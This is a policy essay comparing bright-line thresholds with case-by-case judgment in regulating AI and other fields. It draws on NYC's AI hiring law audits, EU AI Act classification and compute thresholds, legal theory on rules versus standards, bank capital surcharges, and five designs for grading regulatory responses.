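New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is a test case for letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. It applies to automated tools that screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. Since July 2023, an employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not set a standard the results must meet. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

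A tool is covered if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same ranking software, with one covered and the other not, because their recruiters treat the score differently. The European Commission avoids this by disregarding the recruiter's review when it classifies a ranking tool.

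Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and a follow-up survey turned up these documents:

| | Employers | Bias audits | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
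| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The findings do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others should have, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance." The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

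Only 26 employers replied to the survey, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them. Another used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. One employer published an audit on its website with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

The published audits also looked unusually good. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio is 0.75, and American regulators commonly treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, though the tools with published audits may have been fair. A bad result could help a rejected applicant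 sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the damages may be far greater than the city's fines.

Employers may stay out of a category even when its formal consequences are mild. Local Law 144 bans no tools and sets no minimum score, so the severity of its duties can't be the main reason for the low numbers. Liability under other laws, employers' freedom to classify themselves and the small chance of being caught seem more important.

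The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and found it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Enforcement depends on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended improvements, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools.

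These 32 reviews covered only employers that had published something, so they don't show how many others wrongly decided that the law didn't apply to them.

### What companies do under the AI Act

The AI Act also relies on self-classification, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes. Companies can misclassify their systems without trying to evade the rules. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), which collected data on how practitioners apply the Act's classification rules, calls the task "far from straightforward" and cites earlier analyses that found that it requires specialist knowledge. A small company may call its tool low-risk because it misread Annex III, and another may accept the high-risk label unnecessarily to be safe.

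Companies don't have to meet the high-risk duties for recruitment tools until December 2027, however they classify them, so their current behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do once the duties apply. To find out, researchers would have to compare classifications before and after that date, as Tuttle did with drug quantities.

Europe will have better data than New York, but only for some systems. Providers that claim the exemption in Article 6(3) must register, so anyone will be able to count the claims. A provider that decides its tool isn't on the Annex III list doesn't register it, so null compliance will be as much of a problem for those tools as it is in New York.

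### Do AI models cluster below compute thresholds?

The bank and firm studies suggest that any bunching below the compute thresholds should come from developers that would otherwise be slightly over them. These developers would lose little capability by using 5% less compute, and in Europe they would avoid all the duties for models with systemic risk. Leading developers have little reason to stop short because, like the owner who wants 60 employees, they want far more compute than the threshold amounts.

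It is unclear whether this happens, and the public data are poorly suited to finding out. Tuttle had over 50,000 cases, while only a small number of models come close to any compute threshold. If ten models landed near 10^25 FLOP in a year, and each was equally likely to fall on either side, six or more would fall below it by chance more than a third of the time. Many developers also don't disclose their training compute, and an outside estimate that could be off by a factor of two can't show whether a model is at 90% or 110% of the threshold.

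A model just below the threshold would not prove that its developer was avoiding regulation either. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but developers have good reasons to save compute even without a law, since chips are expensive and efficient training lets them build more models for the same money. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would need reliable compute figures from before and after a threshold took effect, and preferably a change in the threshold. If the Commission raises its threshold, they could check whether models start to cluster below the new one.

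## When does a bright line protect better than case-by-case judgment?

Whether a bright line or case-by-case judgment protects people better depends on how often each goes wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Companies and officials both exploit bright lines, which is a reason for the law to have fewer of them. But officials who judge cases one at a time also make mistakes, and they work more slowly.

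### Deciding in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of timing. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterward. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because every company must guess what an official will consider "reasonable" and every official must decide the question again in each case.

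Whether a rule or a standard costs less depends on the number of cases. Suppose a detailed rule on hiring tools costs €2 million to research and write and €1,000 to apply to each tool, while a standard costs €100,000 to write and €20,000 to apply to each tool. With ten tools, the rule costs €2.01 million in total and the standard €300,000. With 100 tools, each costs €2.1 million. With 1,000 tools, the rule costs €3 million and the standard €20.1 million.

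Kaplow also argues that companies are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A court that defines "reasonable" testing after a disaster helps only the companies that come later.

On this reasoning, the AI Act has its tests partly the wrong way round. It classifies hiring tools, which are numerous and similar, by a standard (whether the output materially influences a decision), but classifies a few dozen very different large models by a number. The Commission's draft guidelines partly correct this for hiring tools, because each example they settle in advance, such as the CV filing tool, spares many providers from working out the answer themselves. The number for large models is easier to defend than this reasoning suggests, because developers need to know before training whether they will have extra duties. It also determines only which developers have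 those duties, while standards still govern what the duties require.

Kaplow treats how detailed a law should be as a separate question from whether to decide its content in advance. A rule can set one speed limit for every road, or different limits for rain, fog and school hours. People who object that a rule catches harmless cases are therefore often objecting to its simplicity. Legislators could set a lower compute threshold for models trained on data about viruses, but they would have to know now which data will make models dangerous in two years. If nobody knows, a detailed rule would be based on a guess, and this is the main weakness of deciding in advance how to regulate the most advanced AI.

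### Light switches and dimmers

Kolber focuses more on the consequences of a classification. He compares many criminal laws to a light switch, which does nothing until it reaches a certain point and then turns the light fully on. He wants more laws to work like a dimmer, so that a small change in the facts brings a small change in the consequences. A law with only two outcomes forces officials to round every case up or down, and in criminal law the "rounding error" can be years in prison.

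Kolber (2021) adds in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that mistakes have smaller consequences under smooth laws. Suppose a provider calculates that it used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, but the true figure is 5% higher, just over the European threshold. If the law required testing in proportion to compute, the model would get about 5% too little. Under the AI Act, the same mistake could lead the provider to believe it had none of the five extra duties when it had all of them.

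Smoothing has worked in American accident law. Many states used to deny all compensation to victims who were even slightly at fault. Most now reduce the payment according to the victim's share of the fault, although some still cut it off above a certain share. But money is easy to divide, while some AI duties, such as reporting an incident to the authorities, can't be scaled down the way testing can.

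Kolber also warns against drawing a line without knowing what it is for. He imagines someone who must divide a hundred women into "tall" and "not tall" without being told whether the purpose is to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. Jurors have a similar problem when deciding whether a driver's recklessness was "extreme" enough for murder, because courts usually do not tell them what sentence follows. For the same reason, he doubts that judges should borrow classifications from places with different penalties.

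Colorado's new law and the AI Act both use the test of whether a tool materially influences a decision. If it does, Colorado requires transparency and paperwork, while the EU can impose the full set of high-risk duties. A Colorado court might sensibly read the phrase broadly because the consequences there are light, and its ruling would then be a poor guide for European authorities despite the shared test.

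Kolber's suggestion that jurors should know the sentence is less convincing. He considers the objection that jurors might refuse to convict if they thought the sentence too harsh, and replies that uninformed jurors add random error to very high-stakes decisions. But the prosecutors who recorded so many cases at 280 grams knew what sentence that quantity triggered. Knowing the consequences can help officials put a line in the right place, but it also gives them a reason to misclassify cases.

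### Vagueness as a way to soften a cliff

A vague standard can itself give companies a more gradual incentive to take care. If companies know exactly how much care the law requires, many will do only that much, because they pay for every accident they cause if they fall slightly short and for none once they meet the requirement. If they are unsure where a court will set the minimum, each further precaution lowers their chance of having to pay.

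*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) shows mathematically that legal uncertainty can be useful. In the analysis, companies take more care when it is cheap for them and less when it is expensive, without any official having to measure those costs. People also guess what is "reasonable" partly from their own situation, so those who can easily take care expect the law to demand more.

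Under the AI Act's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity, a rich developer may assume that it needs guards, secure chips and a large security team, while a start-up assumes that good passwords and encryption will do. This is efficient if the companies differ mainly in what security costs them, as in Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's analysis, but dangerous if the start-up's model would do just as much harm if stolen. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also acknowledge earlier findings that uncertainty can lead people to take too much care, or too little if the law is so unpredictable that extra care hardly changes their odds of being held liable.

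Vagueness also softens the cliff only until an authority decides which side of it a company is on.

### Can anyone rank the cases in the middle?

A tool that is 60% of the way to being high-risk could in principle get 60% of the duties, but someone would first have to establish the 60%. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, argue that measuring this is generally impossible for the disputed cases that reach courts.

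The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott uses crowds as an example. A thousand people scattered around Hyde Park might be a borderline crowd, and so might six people shouting outside a government building. Seven people shouting are more of a crowd than six, but they aren't clearly more of a crowd than the thousand, even if the six and the thousand had seemed about equal. Size and density both matter, and nothing determines how to combine them.

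AI risks can be just as hard to rank. Suppose tool A slightly lowers the scores of 100,000 applicants for shop jobs, and tool B wrongly rejects 200 applicants for pilot training. A regulator might consider them about equally harmful. Tool C is the same as B but wrongly rejects 210 people, so it is worse than B. But C is not necessarily worse than A, because ten more rejections make it little easier to compare a small harm to many people with a large harm to a few.

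Better measurements would not solve this problem. Katz and Sandroni point out that one could rank negligent acts by their expected harm or by how far that harm exceeds the benefit. Suppose one AI system has an expected harm of 100 and a benefit of 90, and another has an expected harm of 40 and a benefit of 5. The first system ranks worse by expected harm, but the second ranks worse by harm minus benefit, which is 35 for the second system and 10 for the first.

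Katz and Sandroni conclude that this is why courts choose between all and nothing. They imagine a committee with about six jobs to fill and a hundred candidates. It agrees to hire three and reject ninety but can't agree on the other seven. Because it has no convincing way to rank the seven, it will be tempted to hire either three people or ten.

The committee's two options resemble the errors of an all-or-nothing AI law. A legislature that regulates only the systems everyone considers dangerous leaves a gap, and one that regulates every disputed system over-responds. But the argument is a weak defence of lines, because if the disputed cases have no order, there is no principled place to draw a line among them. Katz and Sandroni themselves call the choice between three and ten "ad hoc".

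A regulator can also grade its response without ranking every case. It could require the provider of tool A to test for bias, because the tool affects so many people, and require employers to review everyone tool B rejects, because each rejection matters so much. Katz and Sandroni draw most of their examples from verdicts on past conduct, such as whether a killing was self-defence, but precautions are easier to divide than verdicts.

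Regulators may not even share courts' reluctance to impose compromises. Katz and Sandroni acknowledge that parties often settle disputes halfway, though they think such settlements lack a principled basis. The AI Office can accept commitments from a company, which is much like settling. Katz and Sandroni's argument is strongest against any attempt to calculate each AI system's duties from a single risk score.

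### A worked example

A single score is a simplification, but it is still useful for comparing bright lines with case-by-case judgment. Suppose the risk of AI systems ranges from 0 to 1, with every level equally common. The ideal precaution equals the risk, so a system with a risk of 0.4 should get a precaution of 0.4. The loss is the square of the difference between the actual and ideal precaution, so large errors count much more than small ones.

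If the law draws a line at 0.5, requiring no precautions below it and the maximum above it, a system at 0.1 causes a loss of only 0.01, but one at 0.49 causes a loss of 0.24. The average loss over all systems is 1/12, or about 0.083. A regulator that ignored risk and required a precaution of 0.5 from everybody would produce the same average loss.

If the line stays where it is but the two levels of precaution become 0.25 and 0.75, no system is more than 0.25 away from its ideal. The average loss falls to 1/48, or about 0.021, so three quarters of the original loss came from the extreme consequences.

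Alternatively, officials could assess each system and require as much precaution as they think it needs. Suppose their estimates are right on average but have an error variance of 0.04, so that a typical error is about 0.2. The average loss is then 0.04. Very high or low estimates are often partly due to error, so officials can reduce this loss by moving every estimate about a third of the way back towards the average of 0.5. An estimate of 0.9 would become 0.77, and the average loss would fall to about 0.027.

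| Approach | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Line at 0.5, precaution of 0 or 1 | 0.083 |
| Precaution of 0.5 for every system | 0.083 |
| Individual assessment | 0.040 |
| Individual assessment, with estimates moved towards the average | 0.027 |
| Line at 0.5, precaution of 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.021 |

The moderate line does slightly better here. If officials correct their estimates this way, they do better than the line once their typical error falls below about 0.17. With a typical error of 0.1, their loss is less than half the line's.

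The calculation so far also favors the line by assuming that everyone can see which side a system is on. If officials put a random 10% of systems on the wrong side, the loss from the moderate line rises from 0.021 to 0.046, which is worse than either form of individual assessment. With the extreme consequences, the loss rises from 0.083 to 0.133. If about 2.5% or more of systems are misplaced at random, the moderate line no longer has a lower loss than individual assessment by officials who correct their estimates.

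Mistakes close to the line matter much less. Even if every system between 0.45 and 0.55 were misclassified, the loss from the moderate line would rise only to 0.023, because a system at 0.5 is equally far from both levels of precaution. By this measure, a few companies that slip just under a threshold do less damage than one very dangerous system that nobody recognises.

Real lines usually depend on a proxy for risk. If the proxy is no more accurate than the officials' own estimates, with the same typical error of 0.2 and errors that follow a bell curve, the loss from the moderate line is about 0.040. The line then has no advantage in accuracy, so it must be justified by factors the calculation leaves out, such as cost, speed and resistance to pressure.

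### Conditions that favour a line

Irreversible harm is a strong reason to decide in advance. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a later ruling that the release was unreasonable protects nobody from that model. The worked example understates the danger because it treats too much and too little precaution as equally bad. If too little is ten times as bad, the best levels of precaution on the two sides of the line rise from 0.25 and 0.75 to about 0.38 and 0.88. Irreversibility is therefore mainly a reason to require more precaution on both sides. It supports a bright line only to the extent that companies would otherwise misjudge what they must do before they act.

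Bright lines also help when people need to decide quickly. American police can arrest someone in public without a warrant if they have good reason to believe that the person has committed a felony. Kolber shows that the category of felonies has changed so much over the centuries that it is a poor guide to which crimes are serious. He still finds it hard to think of a better test, because officers can apply this one on the spot. A compute threshold is similarly quick to apply when a developer is planning a training run.

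A bright line also protects better when powerful firms put pressure on regulators, because a fixed number, like an absolute ban, leaves a company less to bargain over. Companies can still lobby to change the number, and France and Germany have done so for theirs in the EU, but that is one public dispute that journalists and rivals can follow, instead of dozens of private ones. If the lobbying succeeds, however, every case gets the wrong treatment at once.

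Kaplow's analysis suggests that a bright line saves money when there are many similar cases. It also makes treatment more equal. Authorities in 27 EU countries will classify hiring tools under the AI Act. If each relied on its own sense of what is risky, the providers of two nearly identical tools could have different duties in Lisbon and Helsinki.

A bright line protects well only if it uses a good proxy, one that tracks the danger and that companies can't change without also changing the danger. Headcount fails the second condition when a company can report a false number while keeping the same employees. Compute now meets the second condition better than it tracks the danger.

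### Conditions that favour individual judgment

Officials can reasonably learn from experience if harm is limited and they can put it right. If a hiring tool turns out to favour younger applicants, an authority can order the provider to correct it, and employers can reconsider people they rejected. A mistaken decision still hurts those people, but officials learn from it what to look for in the next tool. If a fixed line is wrong, officials have to keep applying it until someone changes the law.

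Case-by-case judgment is also worth its cost when cases are few, varied and important. A €1 million assessment is far too expensive for a bakery's hiring tool but cheap for a model with hundreds of millions of users. If there are only a few dozen such models, officials can hardly justify judging each by a single fact.

The danger may also depend on how people use a system. Legislators can list only the dangerous uses they foresee. An official reviewing an actual case can consider a use that nobody thought of, provided the law lets the official act on it.

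Bright lines go out of date when technology changes quickly, as the EU's compute threshold has. A requirement that tests reflect the "state of the art" becomes stricter as tests improve, without any amendment, but a company may not know what the phrase currently requires.

With a bright line, companies also know how close to danger they may go. A developer that is certain it has no extra duties at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has no legal reason to take extra care there. Under a vague standard, a cautious developer leaves a safety margin. Economists usually regard that margin as waste, but it may be welcome if the activity could cause a catastrophe. Losing it somewhat weakens the case for bright lines where harm is irreversible, though only for developers that fear the penalty.

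Severe consequences are perhaps the strongest reason to look at the individual case. In the worked example, the error from each misclassified system is twice as large when the law requires all or nothing as when it requires 0.25 or 0.75. A government that wants to exclude a supplier or take a product off the market should therefore be surer of its facts than one that wants a report. If legislators can't make a severe consequence milder, they can at least require officials to give reasons for it, as Congress did in the supply chain statutes.

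### What 36 people can assess

Judging cases individually takes skilled staff. The unit that evaluates models at the EU's AI Office had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech article, reports that eight think tanks concerned with AI safety and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030.

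By an early count, more than 30 models had passed the European compute threshold by mid-2025, about one for each person in the unit. If a thorough evaluation takes three people four months, 36 people working on nothing else could complete 36 evaluations a year. They would have no time for new versions of those models, providers' rebuttals, or models below the threshold that might deserve designation. A unit of 160 could do all of that and examine the largest models more than once.

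A small team can act quickly when it only has to ask questions. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But reading a company's answers is much easier than testing its model. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

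AI Founders expects the shortage to make enforcement selective and dependent on complaints. That seems plausible for general-purpose models, but the article treats the 36 as responsible for AI across the whole EU, although national authorities will supervise most hiring tools and other high-risk systems. The number is therefore weak evidence about whether those authorities can judge individual cases well.

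For large models, the shortage of evaluators is a good reason to keep a threshold for now, because without one the unit would have to choose among all general-purpose models on its own. But a threshold can't make up for missing expertise if it no longer picks out the most dangerous models, so the shortage doesn't justify relying on it alone. The shortage is also partly a political choice. If the EU paid for 160 evaluators, it could rely less on compute and more on their findings.

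## How can a law keep a clear trigger and still grade its response?

A regulator with few evaluators needs a clear trigger to choose which models to examine, but that trigger does not also have to determine the regulator's response. At least five designs separate the trigger from the response. They differ in which form of foreclosure they reduce and in their drawbacks.

### A compute filter followed by tests

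*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute, capability and risk thresholds different roles. A compute threshold serves only as a first filter, as in Heim and Koessler's proposal. The developer then tests any model above it against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra safety measures. One such level would be the ability to give a beginner usable instructions for a biological weapon. A risk threshold is more direct because it limits the probability of the harm itself. American aviation rules, for instance, limit the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

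Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to decide where the capability thresholds should go. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. Officials decide that releasing a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack.
2. Analysts map the steps from the model's abilities to the harm. Suppose they assume that ten groups a year try to make such a weapon.
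3. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. The capability threshold is the test result at which experts expect that much help.
4. If safeguards block nine in ten attempts to get this help, the developer may release a model that would give ten times as much help without them.

If the true number of groups is a hundred, the capability threshold in this example is ten times too lenient. Intelligence agencies may know the number, but developers usually don't. Because such estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

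The two-stage test reduces over-response because a model that crosses the compute threshold but proves weak needs little regulation beyond testing. The AI Act's rebuttal procedure has a similar effect, but only for providers that contest the classification. Neither helps with a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

The main burden is the testing, and someone has to make sure that developers act on the results. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written their own capability thresholds. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, each of the three leading developers has since walked back or worked around its safety commitments.

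ARI's later blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would therefore have a federal regulator set minimum standards. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with 10^26 FLOP and have spent $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish which test results would lead it to act, for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government examiners would check whether each developer's plan is good enough and whether the developer follows it. The standards could never allow a lower margin of safety than before, which would stop developers from backsliding but make an overly strict standard hard to correct.

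Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. This is a good objection to using capability as the only trigger, but it is weaker against a two-stage test, in which the compute threshold already obliges the developer to look for them.

### Charges that rise with the risk

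The largest global banks must fund more of their business with shareholders' money than other banks do, so that losses are less likely to make them fail. *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a Federal Reserve proposal from March, describes how this capital surcharge works in the United States. The Federal Reserve scores each bank on factors such as size, complexity and links to other financial firms. A bank that reaches 130 points must hold extra capital worth at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments weighted by risk. Under a second, American scoring method, the surcharge rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points.

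The Fed has noticed that scores on this second method tend to cluster just below the next step, especially at the end of the year. Studies it cites found that some banks temporarily shrink the activities that count. It has proposed to measure most of these activities as averages over the year, and to replace each large step with five small ones, 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, the smaller steps would have this effect:

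| Score | Surcharge now | Surcharge with smaller steps |
|---|---|---|
| 329 | 1.5% ($15 billion) | 1.7% ($17 billion) |
| 330 | 2.0% ($20 billion) | 1.8% ($18 billion) |
| Extra capital for one more point | $5 billion | $1 billion |

The jump at the entry threshold would remain. When this bank goes from 129 to 130 points on the first method, it needs at least $10 billion in extra capital, ten times what each proposed step would add. Graded charges therefore reduce over-response within a category, but they don't make entry into it gradual unless legislators start the charge near zero.

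For other financial firms, by contrast, American law uses a yes-or-no test. A council of regulators led by the Treasury decides whether an insurer or similar company could threaten the financial system. If it decides that one could, the Fed supervises that company and applies stricter standards. The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, before the Fed had written the capital standards for such insurers, so MetLife could not know what designation would cost. It sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation. She held that the council had ignored its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial difficulty, and had not considered the cost of designation. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by that October the council had released the three other companies it had designated.

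The severity of the label only partly explains the retreat. One of the three, GE Capital, had sold off much of its business, which is what a regulator might hope for. Still, a company has far more reason to fight a yes/no label than a ten-point difference in a score.

In 2018, Congress moved from a single threshold towards tiers for ordinary banks. Until then, every bank with at least $50 billion in assets had faced stricter standards. Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed apply some standards to banks with at least $100 billion. A year later, regulators sorted banks above $100 billion into four categories based on size and on risky activities such as cross-border business.

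The reform both graded the rules and loosened them, and the two effects are hard to separate. Silicon Valley Bank was in the lightest of the four categories when it failed in March 2023. The Fed's own review found that the tailored approach had impeded supervision by lowering standards and adding complexity. A graded system can still fail to protect if the requirements in its lower grades are too weak.

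An AI law could also borrow from the bank scores to keep a compute threshold up to date. The first method compares each bank with a worldwide total, so the threshold rises automatically as the industry grows. The American method uses fixed multipliers, so a bank that grows only as fast as the economy can still end up with a higher surcharge. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the international rules. The Fed now proposes yearly adjustments for growth. An AI law could set its threshold at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. That would keep the rules focused on the leading developers, but it would release a dangerous model from them once competitors trained large enough ones.

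For AI, the closest equivalent of a surcharge would be a testing budget or an insurance requirement that rises with a model's score, but someone would first have to design a score that tracks how dangerous the model is.

### Scoring the situation

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose to classify AI systems by the situation in which people use them. They wrote about drafts of the AI Act and borrowed their method from research on climate risk. An assessor looks at four factors:

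- The hazard, such as biased data or a model whose workings nobody can inspect.
- The exposure, meaning the people and rights that the system may affect.
- The vulnerability of those people, for example because they are poor or because their judge doesn't understand the software.
- The response, meaning the safeguards that already exist.

The factors can make each other worse, as when biased data does more damage because nobody can see how the model uses it. The assessor combines the factors into a likelihood and a severity, and a grid converts these into one of the Act's four risk levels. A "serious" harm with a likelihood of 20% to 60% makes a system high-risk, and above 60% the risk is unacceptable. Courts that use the same software to predict reoffending could therefore face different rules, depending on their safeguards.

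Novelli and colleagues then test whether the resulting level is proportionate, with a formula adapted from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

result = (interference × weight of the goal) ÷ (importance of protection × weight of the right)

Interference measures how much the legal restrictions hinder the goal the software serves. It is 16 for a ban, 4 for high-risk duties, 2 for limited-risk duties and 1 for minimal risk. The suggested range for a proportionate result is 1 to 4. A higher result means the restrictions are too strict, and a lower one means they are too lenient.

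In their example, software that predicts reoffending serves public safety, which has a weight of 4. The competing principle, that punishment should depend on guilt, has a weight of 4 and an importance of 4. A ban scores (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4, so they conclude that it may be appropriate. But high-risk duties score (4 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 1, which is also inside the range. Limited-risk duties, at 0.5, fall outside it, so the formula excludes them but does not settle the choice between a ban and high-risk duties.

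Another part of their test could settle it. If two measures protect people equally well, the regulator should choose the one that interferes less. But the regulator and the company are likely to disagree about whether high-risk duties protect people as well as a ban.

Scenario scoring can reduce both over-response and gaps, because a system's risk level can move up or down regardless of which list the system is on. But it makes the law less certain, and the grid still has sharp thresholds. A "major" harm is a limited risk at a likelihood of 19% but a high risk at 21%, which would be absurd if the harm were a mass-casualty attack. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assign compulsory weights to rights in advance, and that authorities in different countries might reach different results. They suggest that the Commission could fix the main factors and weights for each use, and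 that a few companies could try the method first.

They think reclassification by authorities is the least practical use of their method. They are more hopeful that companies could use it to show that a listed system poses no significant risk, or to manage risks internally. The Commission's draft guidelines have since nearly ruled out the first of these uses by treating the four exemptions from the high-risk label as exhaustive. Teichmann's proposal in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* is more modest and fits the final Act better. It leaves the categories alone and adjusts duties such as human oversight, data governance and cybersecurity to how severe and uncertain the risk is.

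### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large AI developers as companies. Their sample text covers a developer if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The rules could then apply to all of the developer's risky activities.

One of their reasons is that training compute is getting harder to define. It is unclear whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, or whether compute from daily use counts when a model keeps learning after release. Officials could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers would look for the interpretation that kept them below the threshold. Accountants and legislators are more familiar with company spending.

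Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a developer could run hundreds of small models together, each far below the compute threshold. A company-based law can cover all of these, as well as models that never leave the company, which the AI Act may not cover. It also avoids disputes over when an updated model counts as new, because the company can report on all its models at regular intervals.

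A company trigger therefore closes gaps inside large companies. It does little to prevent over-response, because Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open, from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo. A law that imposed the heaviest duties at $1 billion would increase the burden as abruptly as any compute threshold.

Companies might try to evade the law by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. A law that applies only to the biggest spenders also won't cover many cheap models from small companies if those models become able to help with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem, though they recommend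 investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

Legislators can combine a compute test with a spending test, as California did with a revenue test. ARI's blueprint covers only developers that meet both the compute and spending thresholds. This spares more harmless companies but misses more dangerous models than a law covering developers that meet either threshold.

### A power over any model, with mild measures first

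EU authorities already have residual powers over physically unsafe products. Legislators could create a similar power over dangerous AI models of any class, so that authorities could act on those the threshold misses. To limit excessive responses, the law could require authorities with this power to consider milder measures first, as the American supply chain law does. Judges would also have less reason to narrow a category if classification did not automatically trigger severe consequences.

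ARI's blueprint includes part of this design, but only for large developers. If its standards don't cover a danger, senior officials could order a specific safeguard, halt development or recall a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. ARI lists the possible measures without ranking them. If officials also had a duty to consider milder measures, one who wanted a recall would have to explain why, for example, a filter on questions about viruses would not be enough.

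Officials can use a residual power only after they learn of a danger, and the power doesn't require anyone to test models for one. Companies also can't tell in advance what officials will demand. But governments may intervene even without a statute that sets the conditions. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models, based on criteria the administration had not specified.

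### One model under all five designs

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer spends $400 million a year on AI research and development, including $150 million on training. In tests, the model gives a beginner some help with making a biological weapon, but slightly too little to reach the capability threshold. The developer plans to offer the model as an online service with filters and may publish the weights later.

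As an example of a graded charge, suppose the law requires developers to set aside a budget for outside testing. The budget is 1% of the model's training cost at 10^26 FLOP, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each further 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $100 million would therefore require a testing budget of $1.1 million.

| Design | What the developer must do | What would change the result |
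|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then tests | Test the model, take basic precautions | A slightly worse test result, or 10% less compute |
| Graded charge | Spend $1.1 million on outside testing | More compute would raise the sum a little |
| Scenario scoring | Probably light duties for the filtered service, heavier ones for published weights | Who can use the model, and with what safeguards |
| Company trigger at $1 billion | Nothing | Much higher spending |
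| Residual power, mild measures first | Nothing until officials see a danger, then perhaps improve the filters | Evidence of severe and imminent harm |

The company trigger protects least in this case. The law would cover the same model if a company that spends $2 billion a year had trained it, even with a tenth of the compute. The graded charge rises most gradually, but it depends on the model's size and not on the biology result, which is the most worrying fact about the model.

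Three designs can respond to that result, but only the compute filter ensures that someone produces it. If the developer had used 10% less compute, the filter would not have required it to test, and only a residual power, of the five designs, would be sure to cover the model. The compute filter and the residual power therefore work better together than either does alone. Only scenario scoring adjusts the duties automatically when the developer moves from a filtered service to published weights, although a two-stage law could require new tests before such a change.

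### Lobbying, extra lines and delay

Critics of graded systems expect them to invite lobbying, and the dispute over the bank surcharge supports this. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports that the Fed's proposal would cut the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks, asks for a deeper cut in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, to reflect all economic growth since 2012. Banks also disagree with each other about a change to one term in the formula. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorganChase and Bank of America have raised concerns about it, according to Volkova's *Clash of titans* (2026).

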